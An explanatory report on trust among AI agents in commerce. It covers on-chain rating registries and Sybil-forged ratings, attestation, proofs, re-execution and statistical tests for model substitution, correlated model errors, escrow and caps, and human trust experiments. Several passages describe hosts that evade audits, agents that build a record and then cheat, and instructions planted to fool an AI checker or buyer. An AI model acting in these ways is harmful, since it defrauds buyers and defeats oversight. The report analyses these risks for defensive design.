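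Coordination doesn't prove fraud, though, because a monitoring service that automatically tests thousands of agents could leave a similar trail. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings typically raised scores on Ethereum but lowered them on BSC and Base, which would be odd if owners were mainly praising their own agents. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the share of reviewers with a common funder. They are strong evidence about the largest groups but only weakly support conclusions about any particular reviewer.

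Removing the flagged entries leaves 28,425 of the 34,461 rated agents, or 82%, without any feedback. (Another table in the study gives shares of 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% for the three blockchains, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is the same.)

Other evidence against the ratings does not depend on the Sybil method. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents had no link to a registration file, so it is hard to see what service most of their reviewers could have used. Xiong and colleagues also found that about 94% of reviewers on Base had never sent a payment of the kind that agents there usually accept. These reviewers wrote 95% of the feedback. Some of them may have used free services or paid from another wallet, but a buyer cannot use the registry to distinguish them from reviewers who never dealt with the agent.

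### What a thousand false ratings would cost

Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of one rating at $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. These figures cover only the network fee for writing the rating. A thousand ratings from one existing wallet would cost about $55 on Ethereum, $4.20 on BSC or $2.70 on Base.

A careful buyer would notice a thousand ratings from the same wallet, so a seller imitating a thousand customers would also have to fund a thousand wallets. If each transfer costs as much as a rating, the total doubles to $110 on Ethereum, $8.40 on BSC and $5.40 on Base, plus any small balances left in the wallets. These are rough estimates because fees vary from hour to hour. On Base, a seller that stole one $100 deposit would still recover the cost many times over.

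If the buyer's software takes a simple average, the seller needs only one false rating. Suppose the agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the seller wants the average to be *T*. It has to submit a rating of

*v* = (*n* + 1)*T* − *nm*

If an agent has 20 ratings that average 60, one more rating of 795 raises the average to 95 (21 × 95 − 20 × 60 = 795). The registry accepts that rating because it allows values up to 10³⁸. A single rating can also lower a competitor's average. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and they calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

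A buyer could block this by ignoring scores outside 0 to 100. The seller would then need at least *n*(*T* − *m*)/(100 − *T*) perfect ratings, which is 140 in this example and would cost about 38 cents in fees on Base. Limiting each score therefore helps little while ratings are so cheap to write. There was not yet much to steal, however, since the median agent on Base whose payments the researchers could trace had received only $0.70.

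### Whether an agent can have a reputation

Hu and colleagues argue that a better registry would not solve the main problem. In their account, reputation is a loop: a community observes what a party does, rewards or punishes it, and uses the record to decide whom to deal with next. For this to work, the party must persist, behave much as it did before and deal with the same community repeatedly. Both sides must remember, and others must be able to observe what happened. A bad record must harm the party that earned it, a new identity must be hard to get, and bystanders must learn from what happens to offenders.

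Most of these conditions roughly hold for people, because each person has one body, with one face and one history, and can't be copied. An operator can replace an AI agent's model, instructions, tools or memory while keeping its name. Hu and colleagues cite research in which changing only the instructions, by assigning a model a persona, increased toxic output up to sixfold. They also note that ordinary use does not alter a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so an agent learns nothing lasting from a penalty unless someone retrains it or stores the lesson in its memory. Their title compares the agent to a person with dissociative identity disorder, whose separate identity states share one credit score.

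This leaves several ways to escape a record or borrow one. The laptop seller could earn a thousand good ratings with an expensive model, then switch to a cheaper one that misquotes delivery dates. After complaints, it could discard the agent and register an identical one. Someone else could copy a trusted agent by training a model on its answers, then alter the copy and profit from the resemblance. An agent could also complete thousands of small, honest deals within hours and then cheat on a large one.

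The argument is mostly conceptual, and parts of it prove less than Hu and colleagues claim. They call reputation structurally inapplicable to agents, yet they accept that RepuNet, a reputation system for simulated groups of agents, succeeded, and they attribute its success to persistent identities, stable configurations and a lack of attackers. If they are right, agents can have useful reputations when someone maintains those conditions, and the objection applies mainly to the open internet.

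Hu and colleagues also recognise that reputation both informs buyers and disciplines sellers. A rating can inform a buyer even if the agent feels nothing, just as a record of breakdowns informs the buyer of a car. Reputation can discipline a seller only if someone minds losing business, but that does not have to be the agent.

### The operator as the party that can lose

The operator is the obvious candidate to bear the consequences of an agent's conduct. A retailer that loses sales because of its agent can correct the instructions or change the model, even if the agent remembers nothing. Hu and colleagues accept similar reasoning for corporations, which have no bodies but whose shareholders and executives can suffer losses. They also accept that operators can bear the consequences for most of today's agents.

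Hu and colleagues think the reply weakens as agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the retailer's agent hires a freight agent, which hires a courier's agent that loses the laptop. The retailer may take the blame for a decision it could neither see nor prevent. Hu and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. The penalty could still do some good, because a retailer that pays for its couriers' mistakes has a reason to choose couriers carefully. But the penalty is less closely connected to the fault with each further delegation.

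In the extreme case, an agent might have no operator left, either because it keeps running after its owner has abandoned it or because it earns enough to pay for its own computing. Hu and colleagues cite reports of autonomous agents that already control their own blockchain wallets. The operator reply fails completely in this case, though a buyer can still refuse to deal with any agent that has no responsible owner.

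The reply can fail much sooner on open registries, because it may be impossible to identify an agent's operator. A wallet address doesn't reveal who controls it or how many other wallets that person has. Registration doesn't show who operates an agent either. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to other addresses. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* lists verifiably connecting user, code and responsibility as a problem that existing work has not fully solved. An operator that can abandon a bad name for a few cents has little reason to protect its name. Reputation then depends on the identity binding that supporters of provenance recommend.

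Even an identified and honest operator cannot guarantee that an old record still applies. The developer may update the model without notice, or the operator may install a new version in good faith and find that it handles orders worse. The retailer will lose business if this continues, but the next few buyers will have relied on ratings of the earlier version.

### Which faults can be repaired

Many of ERC-8004's problems come from choices its designers could change. Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed unit and range for each tag, a median or trimmed mean instead of a simple average, and a limit on how much any one reviewer can contribute. They would also require evidence of a real transaction and make more influential ratings cost more. The evidence would need checking, because reviewers can write anything in the current proof-of-payment field. On Base, the researchers flagged 92.6% of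 entries that claimed a payment, the same share as for entries with no evidence.

Sybil attacks, which use fake identities, are a more general problem for reputation. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful reputation system can resist these attacks if it is symmetric, meaning that it depends only on the pattern of ratings and gives no identity a special status. An attacker can create a fake copy of the whole population, with the same pattern of ratings, and put its own agent in the best position, because nothing in the pattern distinguishes the copy from the original.

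A system can avoid this result by giving some reviewers special status. For example, the shopping agent could count only ratings from customers who paid through a known marketplace. False ratings would then require real purchases or the marketplace's help. But the shopping agent would have to trust the marketplace, and honest sellers from elsewhere would start with no record. Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could post more collateral, begin with low-risk jobs or complete demonstration tasks, but leave open which combination works best.

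Some faults would remain even with honest reviewers and lasting identities. Human ratings drift upwards, for instance. Hu and colleagues report that about 95% of listings on one major platform have ratings near the top, so a high score there is weak evidence about any one listing.

The problem most specific to AI agents is that their parts can be replaced. Hu and colleagues propose cryptographically linking an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. They acknowledge that it is unclear how detailed this link should be. An agent that learns from its customers will never build up a record if every new memory counts as a change. But if only a new model counts, the seller can keep its ratings while telling the agent to push sales harder. If the seller receives 20 ratings a month and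 updates its agent monthly, resetting the reputation at every update would leave buyers with at most 20 relevant ratings. Even if all 20 were good, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

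## The view that trust should rest on checks and limits

The seller's agent may have changed since its last good rating, even if its operator is well known. Some researchers therefore want the shopping agent to rely only on what it can check, and to arrange the purchase so that it loses little if a check fails.

They argue in part that a model's claimed origin can be false even when the customer is paying for it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing how they obtain it. An API is the interface through which software sends text to a model and receives its answer. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers and audited 24 endpoints, or individual models on offer, at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers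 with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence of a model's identity but does not prove it, and that their results do not extend to the other 14 services.

A record is no safer if a thousand false ratings cost a few dollars. The alternative is to reduce the expected loss directly:

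expected loss = *q* × *m* × *L*

Here *q* is the share of sellers who would cheat, *m* is the share of cheats that the check misses, and *L* is the amount at risk. If one seller in five would keep a $100 deposit, an unchecked buyer loses $20 on average. Without knowing who the seller is, the buyer can reduce this to $5 with a check that catches three cheats in four, and to $1 by also lowering the deposit to $20.

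### Hardware attestation

An attestation can show which program and model a machine is running. The company hosting the model loads it into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The system computes a hash, a short string that changes if any part of the software or the model's weights changes. The chip signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer controls. The shopping agent checks the signature and compares the hash with one that the developer or an auditor has published. It must also confirm that the attested machine is the one it is connected to, since a dishonest host could attest one machine and answer from another.

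Running a model in a TEE slows a busy server only slightly. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama 3 model on an Nvidia H100 chip with and without a TEE. With one request at a time, the TEE reduced output by 15%, from 117 to 99 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one). With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, output fell by 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4–8% on the same type of chip. For Nvidia's newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report losses of 1–3% with careful configuration but 30–40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

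The buyer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. Hu and Rong mention attacks through side channels, such as power use or timing, and through the hardware supply chain. The buyer also needs something to compare the hash with, so the developer has to publish a reference value and somebody has to be able to inspect the software. If the developer publishes nothing, a buyer can still check whether the hash is the same as last month's. That would show whether old ratings apply to the current model, but not whether the seller has changed instructions that the hash does not cover.

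### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short string tied to those exact weights. The host runs the model on the buyer's prompt and computes a proof that the committed weights produce this answer from this prompt. The buyer can check the proof without the weights and with far less computation than running the model. If the mathematics is sound, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing.

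Computing the proof is the slow part. According to *DiFR* (2025), an early system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. One pass can cover many tokens. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token, which implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, but that estimate assumes a separate proof for every token.

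The newer system that *Sable* describes takes 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter on Qwen2.5-32B, or about 0.02 seconds per token. Proving a 300-token quote would take five to seven seconds if the rate holds for text that short. Some of the improvement comes from a faster chip. The system is not zero-knowledge, so a proof may reveal something about the weights, which a developer with a secret model would not accept. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is a design for commercial APIs that keeps the weights hidden and fixes them at publication, before anyone requests a proof.

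A host can save time by proving only part of a calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the whole calculation. But the buyer has to download about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and a single path might miss cheating elsewhere in the calculation.

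In the laptop case, the seller's instructions are part of the model's input, and the seller will probably want to keep them secret. The buyer could then have a complete proof that the named model wrote the quote and still not know that the seller had told it to exaggerate.

### Re-execution with money at stake

Most answers do not need to be proved if somebody is likely to catch and punish the false ones. In *TAO* (2025), the host commits to the model, the input and the output, and others have a fixed period to challenge the result. If nobody challenges it, the result becomes final with little extra work. If somebody does, the two sides split the calculation into parts, find a part they disagree on and split that again, until a single operation remains. A coordinator then settles the dispute and penalises the loser. If the calculation has 10,000 operations and each round splits it into ten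 parts, four rounds are enough.

The deposit has to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose a host gains *g* from a false answer that nobody catches, forfeits a deposit *D* if someone does, and faces a probability *c* of being caught. Cheating does not pay if

*cD* > (1 − *c*)*g*

A deposit of about $1 is enough to deter a host that saves one cent by using a cheaper model and is caught once in a hundred times. But if a false answer would let the host keep a $100 payment, the deposit has to exceed $9,900. Hu and Rong add that deposits do little against an attacker who is willing to lose the money, and that the penalty comes only after the damage.

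Re-execution can give a client the right output as long as at least one provider is honest. In *Verde* (2025), the client gives the same job to several providers, and a referee resolves any disagreement by the same kind of narrowing. The guarantee assumes that honest runs agree bit for bit, but they normally don't, because different chips and software round numbers differently. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial hosts of two small models, with random word choice switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own machines.

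*TAO* deals with this by allowing a small error in each operation, while *EigenAI* (2026) requires an exact match. The customer's signed request specifies the model, the software versions, the type of chip and the random seed, and anyone who re-runs it in a dispute uses attested hardware. The result stays provisional until the dispute period ends, so a shopping agent that pays before then takes the risk that the result will be overturned. Somebody also has to pay the challengers, who would earn nothing from penalties if every host were honest. ERC-8004's Validation Registry is meant for checks like these.

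### Testing which model an API serves

A statistical test needs only the host's answers, whereas attestation, proof and re-execution need its cooperation. The simpler tests are easy to defeat. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish models from their quantised versions, which store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The classifiers were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, although earlier research had reached about 98% for telling different models apart. Another test, which compares the distribution of answers with that of a reference copy, did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised model. A host can also recognise popular test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

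Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tried to catch hosts that substitute a small share of answers. The auditor needs its own copy of the advertised model. For each answer, it calculates

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σ*σ*ₜ²

where *s*ₜ measures how improbable token *t* is under the advertised model, *H*ₜ is the average value one would expect at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is the variance. Answers from the advertised model should mostly score near zero. Honest hosts use different settings, though, especially for temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. The method therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the host if this count is higher than honest settings would normally produce. The thresholds were between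 five and eight answers out of 200.

The researchers collected 143,955 responses. They built dishonest hosts by mixing real answers from a substitute model with answers they generated from the advertised one. The table gives the share of dishonest hosts that the test caught with 200 requests when 10% of answers came from the substitute. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature, while ordinary answers had up to 400 tokens and used the host's default settings.

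| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
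| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test performed worst on Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. With 400 requests, detection of the copy from the outside host rose to 62% for short answers and 93% for ordinary ones. But on ordinary answers, the test detected the copy from the developer's own platform at most 7% of the time, even when that copy supplied a quarter of the answers.

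The false-alarm rate was below 0.5% for most of the 26 ordinary endpoints, and the highest was 6.9%. But Mei and colleagues relied on documentation and a short probe to judge that these endpoints served the models they advertised, so an endpoint that substituted models undetected would have made the false-alarm rate look better. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics chip.

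This method is useful to a company choosing a host for an open model, but an outsider cannot apply it to Claude or GPT, whose weights are secret. It is also poorly suited to a shopping agent that meets a seller's agent, because practically every seller's agent has custom instructions, and these can look like a substituted model. One host openly adds its own instructions, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with ordinary ones.

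### Checking the work, and the trouble with second opinions

Whether a quote is true usually matters more than which model wrote it. The shopping agent can compare the price with other shops and ask the manufacturer whether the laptop's serial number is genuine. Someone buying software can test it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a job until each part can practically be checked, and hiring an outside auditor where the buyer lacks the expertise.

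These checks catch only the problems they are designed to detect. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a contractor's program can pass every test and still contain a hidden way in for an attacker. Delivered work can also contain planted instructions meant to trick an AI checker into approving it.

When work has no ready test, asking a model from another provider to check it helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

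Models from the same company agreed more often, but models from different companies were not always independent. More accurate models shared more errors even when their makers and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The effect on a second opinion depends on three quantities:

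undetected error = *a* × *b* × *s*

where *a* is how often the first model is wrong, *b* is how often the second is wrong when the first is, and *s* is how often they then give the same wrong answer. Suppose each model errs on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent and they choose among three wrong answers at random, the buyer accepts a shared error 0.33% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3). Kim and colleagues' figure of 60% applies to *s*. If hard questions also raise *b* to 40%, the rate becomes 2.4%, about seven times as high. The second opinion still removes most of the original 10%, but a buyer who assumed independence would rely on it far too much.

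Using random choice as the baseline can make shared errors look more significant than they are, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two models that are both right will appear to share an error if the answer key is wrong. But shared errors also affected a more practical test, in which Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others. The model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes it would have made too. The overstatement was often larger for models from its own provider.

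They also simulated 20 firms that each screened the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3% if every firm had ranked people at random. Weak applicants should rank low everywhere, so shared error accounts for only part of this difference.

Kim and colleagues cite Goel and colleagues, who also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may have changed. A buyer can avoid the problem by using a different kind of check, such as a warehouse record, a test or a person who knows the subject.

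### Caps, escrow and narrow permissions

Since any check can fail, the buyer also needs to limit the damage from a failure, most simply with a spending cap. Hu and Rong describe how payments under AP2 carry a mandate, a signed record of what the owner has authorised, such as a maximum price and the contents of the cart. If the cap is $700 and the payment service enforces it, the shopping agent cannot pay $900, even if an instruction planted in the quote has misled it. The payment service has to enforce the cap because such an instruction could also make the agent ignore a limit in its own prompt.

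An owner who limits how much an agent may risk with each seller also needs an overall limit, such as $100 a day for all new sellers together. Otherwise, if the limit is $50 per seller, an operator who poses as 20 sellers can take $1,000.

Escrow protects a payment that the agent has to make. A third party holds the $100 until the laptop arrives. Tomašev and colleagues propose a version in which the seller also puts up a bond, and the work counts as satisfactory unless the buyer objects within a set period. To object, the buyer has to post a matching bond, which discourages frivolous complaints. A panel of people or AI agents decides any dispute that software cannot settle. The buyer still has to trust whoever holds the money and whoever judges the dispute, and cannot get a refund for a fault that appears after the period ends.

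Transactions also put private information at risk, and a refund cannot undo a leak of someone's address. Narrow permissions can limit what an agent is able to leak. The shopping agent could see which afternoons its owner is free for a delivery without seeing the rest of the calendar. Tomašev and colleagues would have sensitive permissions expire when the task ends, and would stop agents from passing on more access than a helper needs. If the seller's agent hires a courier's agent, for example, the courier gets the delivery address but not the payment record.

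Such limits can make agents more useful as well as safer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) calls this approach bounded autonomy and argues that its economic value lies in enlarging the set of actions that people can safely delegate. An owner who would never give an agent a credit card might give it $50. Limits that are too tight make agents less useful, since an agent that isn't allowed to pay any deposit will lose a good laptop to another buyer. Even with limits, an attacker can trick an agent into misusing the access it has.

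### Proof of the model is not proof of good conduct

The main objection to this view is that its most impressive tools can verify which model is running but not whether it will behave well. Hu and Rong, who favour proof for high-stakes actions, concede that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". A seller could run an attested model from a leading developer and instruct it to promise laptops that are not in stock, and the buyer would lose the deposit even though the attestation was valid.

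Proponents reply that proof of which model is running makes other evidence usable, because a developer's published tests are relevant only if the seller is really running the tested model. It should not be used to ensure good conduct, which has to be handled by checking the work and limiting possible losses. The maintainer in AISI's case avoided harm by rejecting the code, without needing to know what had written it. Hu and Rong therefore propose safeguards that increase with the risk. Reading public information requires little more than an agent's description of itself. Small, reversible payments require signed authorisation and narrow permissions, and actions with serious consequences require attestation or proof, strict limits and a large deposit. In life-critical settings, people also have to approve or supervise what the agents do.

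This reply is convincing for the laptop, where the buyer can inspect the goods and escrow can hold the money. It is weaker for work such as a market report, whose errors are hard to spot. A second model checking the report may make the same error, and an escrow service would probably release the payment before anyone noticed. Capping the price of the report does not limit the losses from acting on it. If a proper check is too expensive, the buyer has to rely on the partner's origin or record to judge whether the work will be good.

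## Do people judge an AI partner by its label or by its conduct?

People who can't check a partner properly have to judge it some other way. If they learn from how partners behave, then publishing records and disclosing which partners are AI systems should help them choose better. But they may respond mainly to an identity label, meaning whatever they hear about who or what a partner is, true or false. They would then trust a partner because of its category or brand, and an honest agent with an unpopular label would lose business despite a good record.

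Experimenters can separate the two influences by hiding the label while conduct varies, or by changing the label while conduct stays the same.

### Generous bots that nobody recognised

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 975 participants in which people and bots competed for other people's trust. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, by the same team, reports two experiments with 675 participants.

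Their game adds a second candidate to the trust game. A selector starts each round with 10 points and meets two candidates. The selector can ask each candidate a question, and both reply in writing. The selector then gives all 10 points to one candidate or keeps them. The points triple, as in the original game, so the chosen candidate has 30 and can return any number of them. Both candidates commit to a return before they know the selector's choice. At the end of the round, all three players see all the decisions, including what the rejected candidate would have returned.

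The trios changed after every round, so candidates couldn't build personal reputations. A selector could still learn which kinds of candidate or message were associated with high returns.

In the first experiment, some groups had 15 people and others had 10 people and 5 bots. The bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had the rules of the game and an invented personality, but no advice on strategy and no memory of earlier rounds. The researchers did not tell participants that bots were present.

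The bots returned 19.1 points on average, and the human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4. Selectors needed 10 points back to break even, so they made an average profit of about 9 points when they chose a bot and about 1.4 when they chose a human. The bots were also easy to recognise in principle, because their messages averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people, even though they were told to write no more than one sentence. Yet when selectors invested, they chose a human 53% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. They missed the most profitable option in 43% of rounds, compared with 32% in the groups without bots.

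The selectors' expectations help explain this. At first they expected 11.8 points from human candidates, fairly close to the true figure of 12.9. By the last round in the analysis they expected 13.7, but humans were returning only 9.7, less than the selector had put in. Selectors also consistently underestimated the bots' returns, by an average of 5.4 points. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors wrongly credited humans with the bots' generosity.

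This need not involve prejudice in favour of humans. If half the candidates return 19.1 points and half return 11.4, someone who cannot tell them apart should expect about 15.3 from each. The selectors' guesses were slightly lower than that and nearly the same for both kinds of candidate, so they had learned from conduct, but only about candidates in general. Once the researchers accounted for these expectations, they found no sign that selectors avoided the bots for any other reason.

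The human candidates did not return more in the groups with bots than in the groups without them. They had little reason to, since selectors still chose them about half the time.

### What a label added

In the second experiment, the researchers told all 300 participants that some candidates might be bots. In half the groups, an icon marked the bots. Without the icon, selectors again chose humans and bots equally often. The icon made selectors less likely to choose bots at first and more likely to choose them later. With it, they chose humans 59% of the time in the first two of the ten rounds and 42% of the time in the last five.

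The selectors also did better with the icon. Their earnings fell short of the best available result by 2.7 points per round, compared with 3.9 points without it.

The two percentages are uncertain because each condition had only 15 groups. If selectors had no preference, a departure from 50% as large as either one would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the selectors' expectations changed in the same direction. By the last round, those who saw the icons expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. They still underestimated the bots by 1.8 points, and the icons did not measurably reduce their overestimate of the humans.

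In this game, selectors still judged labeled partners by their conduct. The label let them average their experiences with bots separately from their experiences with other partners, so a good experience with a bot raised their opinion of bots but not of everybody.

That worked because the label matched a real difference. All the bots ran on one model, and they could not change their behaviour from round to round. If half the bots had returned 19 points and half had returned 4, their average would have been 11.5, almost the same as the humans', and the selectors would have learned nothing useful from the icon about whom to choose. A mixed population of models could easily look like this, especially if some agents work for sellers who have told them to bargain hard.

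### One decision, and no feedback

People who make a single decision about an AI partner behave much like Jiang and colleagues' selectors did in their first rounds. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) recruited 3,552 people online. Of these, 2,905 played five two-player games in which ChatGPT might decide for one of the players. That player was a real participant and received the money whether or not ChatGPT made the decision.

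In some groups, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, while in others the player could choose to delegate. Either way, the partner gave two answers, one to apply if a human had decided and one to apply if ChatGPT had. The table combines these groups.

| Decision | When a human decides for the partner | When ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trust game: sends money | 74% | 62% |
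| Trust game: average amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picks the most popular of five planets | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the stag hunt, cooperating earns a player the most if the other player cooperates too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 10 units of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses.

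A third set of players could delegate secretly, so their partners had to give one answer without knowing whether a human or ChatGPT had decided. An index of how all the choices affected players' earnings was 0.69 for choices about a human, 0.65 for choices about ChatGPT and 0.71 when the partner was unknown. These participants expected others to delegate often, and players secretly delegated 41% of their decisions. The mere possibility of dealing with an AI system thus had no measurable effect on people's behaviour, compared with knowing that their partner was human.

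Only some of the lower figures in the table show misplaced distrust. ChatGPT often returned little in the trust game, so players had good reason to send it money less often, even if they could not have known how little it would return. In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT always cooperated. A player who expected that would earn 8 by defecting and only 5 by cooperating, so the drop in cooperation may show a willingness to take advantage of ChatGPT rather than distrust. The stag hunt gives clearer evidence of misplaced distrust, because ChatGPT always cooperated there too, and players earned 8 if they cooperated with it but only 5 if they did not.

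The method may also have enlarged the gap, because asking people for one answer about a human and another about ChatGPT could suggest that the two ought to differ. The participants were also reacting to a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, which fewer than half of them had used.

An AI label does not lower expectations in every respect. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier quotes the abstract of a laboratory experiment with a guessing game called the beauty contest. In the usual version, each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. If all the players reason this through completely, they all pick zero. Participants picked significantly lower numbers against language models than against people, mainly because more of them picked zero. The title of the experiment's report attributes this to people expecting language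 models to be rational and cooperative. So people may expect an AI partner to calculate well and still be reluctant to trust it with money.

### Why disclosure looks harmful in one study and useful in another

Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency alone is not enough, since earnings fell most where the use of AI was open. Jiang and colleagues conclude that transparency eventually improves people's choices. The two results are compatible if people first judge a labelled AI by their prior beliefs about AI, and feedback then corrects those beliefs. Dvorak and colleagues' players received no feedback between games, so they had only their prior beliefs to go on. Dvorak and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to repeated interaction, where people could discover their mistakes.

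But the experiments also differ in other ways. Jiang and colleagues used a later, more generous model, let people choose between rival partners, and did not have the bots represent anyone. Neither team varied the feedback alone, so the explanation fits the results but has not been tested.

If this is right, who gains from disclosure depends on how often people meet. Someone who buys a laptop every four years would react to the label "AI" as people do in the first round, and would have little chance to learn from the result. That buyer would have to rely on other people's experience, which a shared record could pass on. A perceived social norm may also pass it on. A 2023 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that trust in mixed groups of humans and machines depends on whether people perceive a consensus about cooperative norms. Someone who believes that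 most people deal fairly with AI partners, and that this usually works out, can rely on that belief in place of their own experience.

### A penalty that ten rounds did not remove

Repeated interaction does not always weaken the effect of a label. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three. Each player's screen labelled the two opponents "Human" or "AI", but every player was human. Players did not know which label the others saw for them. In each round the group had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The groups and labels stayed the same for ten rounds.

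In groups with both labels, players who appeared as AI earned £0.73 per round and players who appeared as human earned £0.88, a difference of about 18%. Part of this gap arose because groups left "AI" players out of more deals. "AI" players took part in 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for "human" players. But about 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the deals they joined, and the gap remained when all three players agreed.

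The bias was visible in the opening offers. A player labeled "human" who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI, and kept 6.3. Players who were labeled "AI" to the others, but didn't know it, made much the same distinction.

Every player was human, so ten rounds should have given people some evidence that the label predicted nothing. Yet Godazgar and colleagues found little sign that the gap changed over time. One possible explanation is that the players' results did not show them that the label was misleading. In Jiang and colleagues' game, a selector who passed over a generous bot saw at once how many points they had lost by doing so. A bargainer who offered the "AI" too little and got a deal saw only that the low offer had worked. If the other player accepted it for lack of a better one, the deal even seemed to confirm the belief that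 AI players settle for less. Godazgar and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether people expected AI players to bargain differently or thought they deserved less.

The experiment measured how people treat a partner, which is related to trust but not the same thing. Half the groups read that the AI acted independently, and the other half that it acted on behalf of a human. The gap was £0.16 in the first case and £0.15 in the second. The data cannot rule out a small difference between the two, but participants clearly still penalised the "AI" when a human stood to lose. If sellers behave the same way, the owner of a shopping agent could get worse terms than a person who writes to the seller directly. The sample was entirely American, though, and Godazgar and colleagues do not report whether dropout rates differed between labels.

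The label had no detectable effect when people saw only the group's results. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) tested 236 people in groups of four, each with three humans and one simple program. Half the participants read that the fourth player was human and half that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally, so each token a player contributed returned 0.375 to that player and 0.375 to each of the other three. The program always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the previous round's average contribution.

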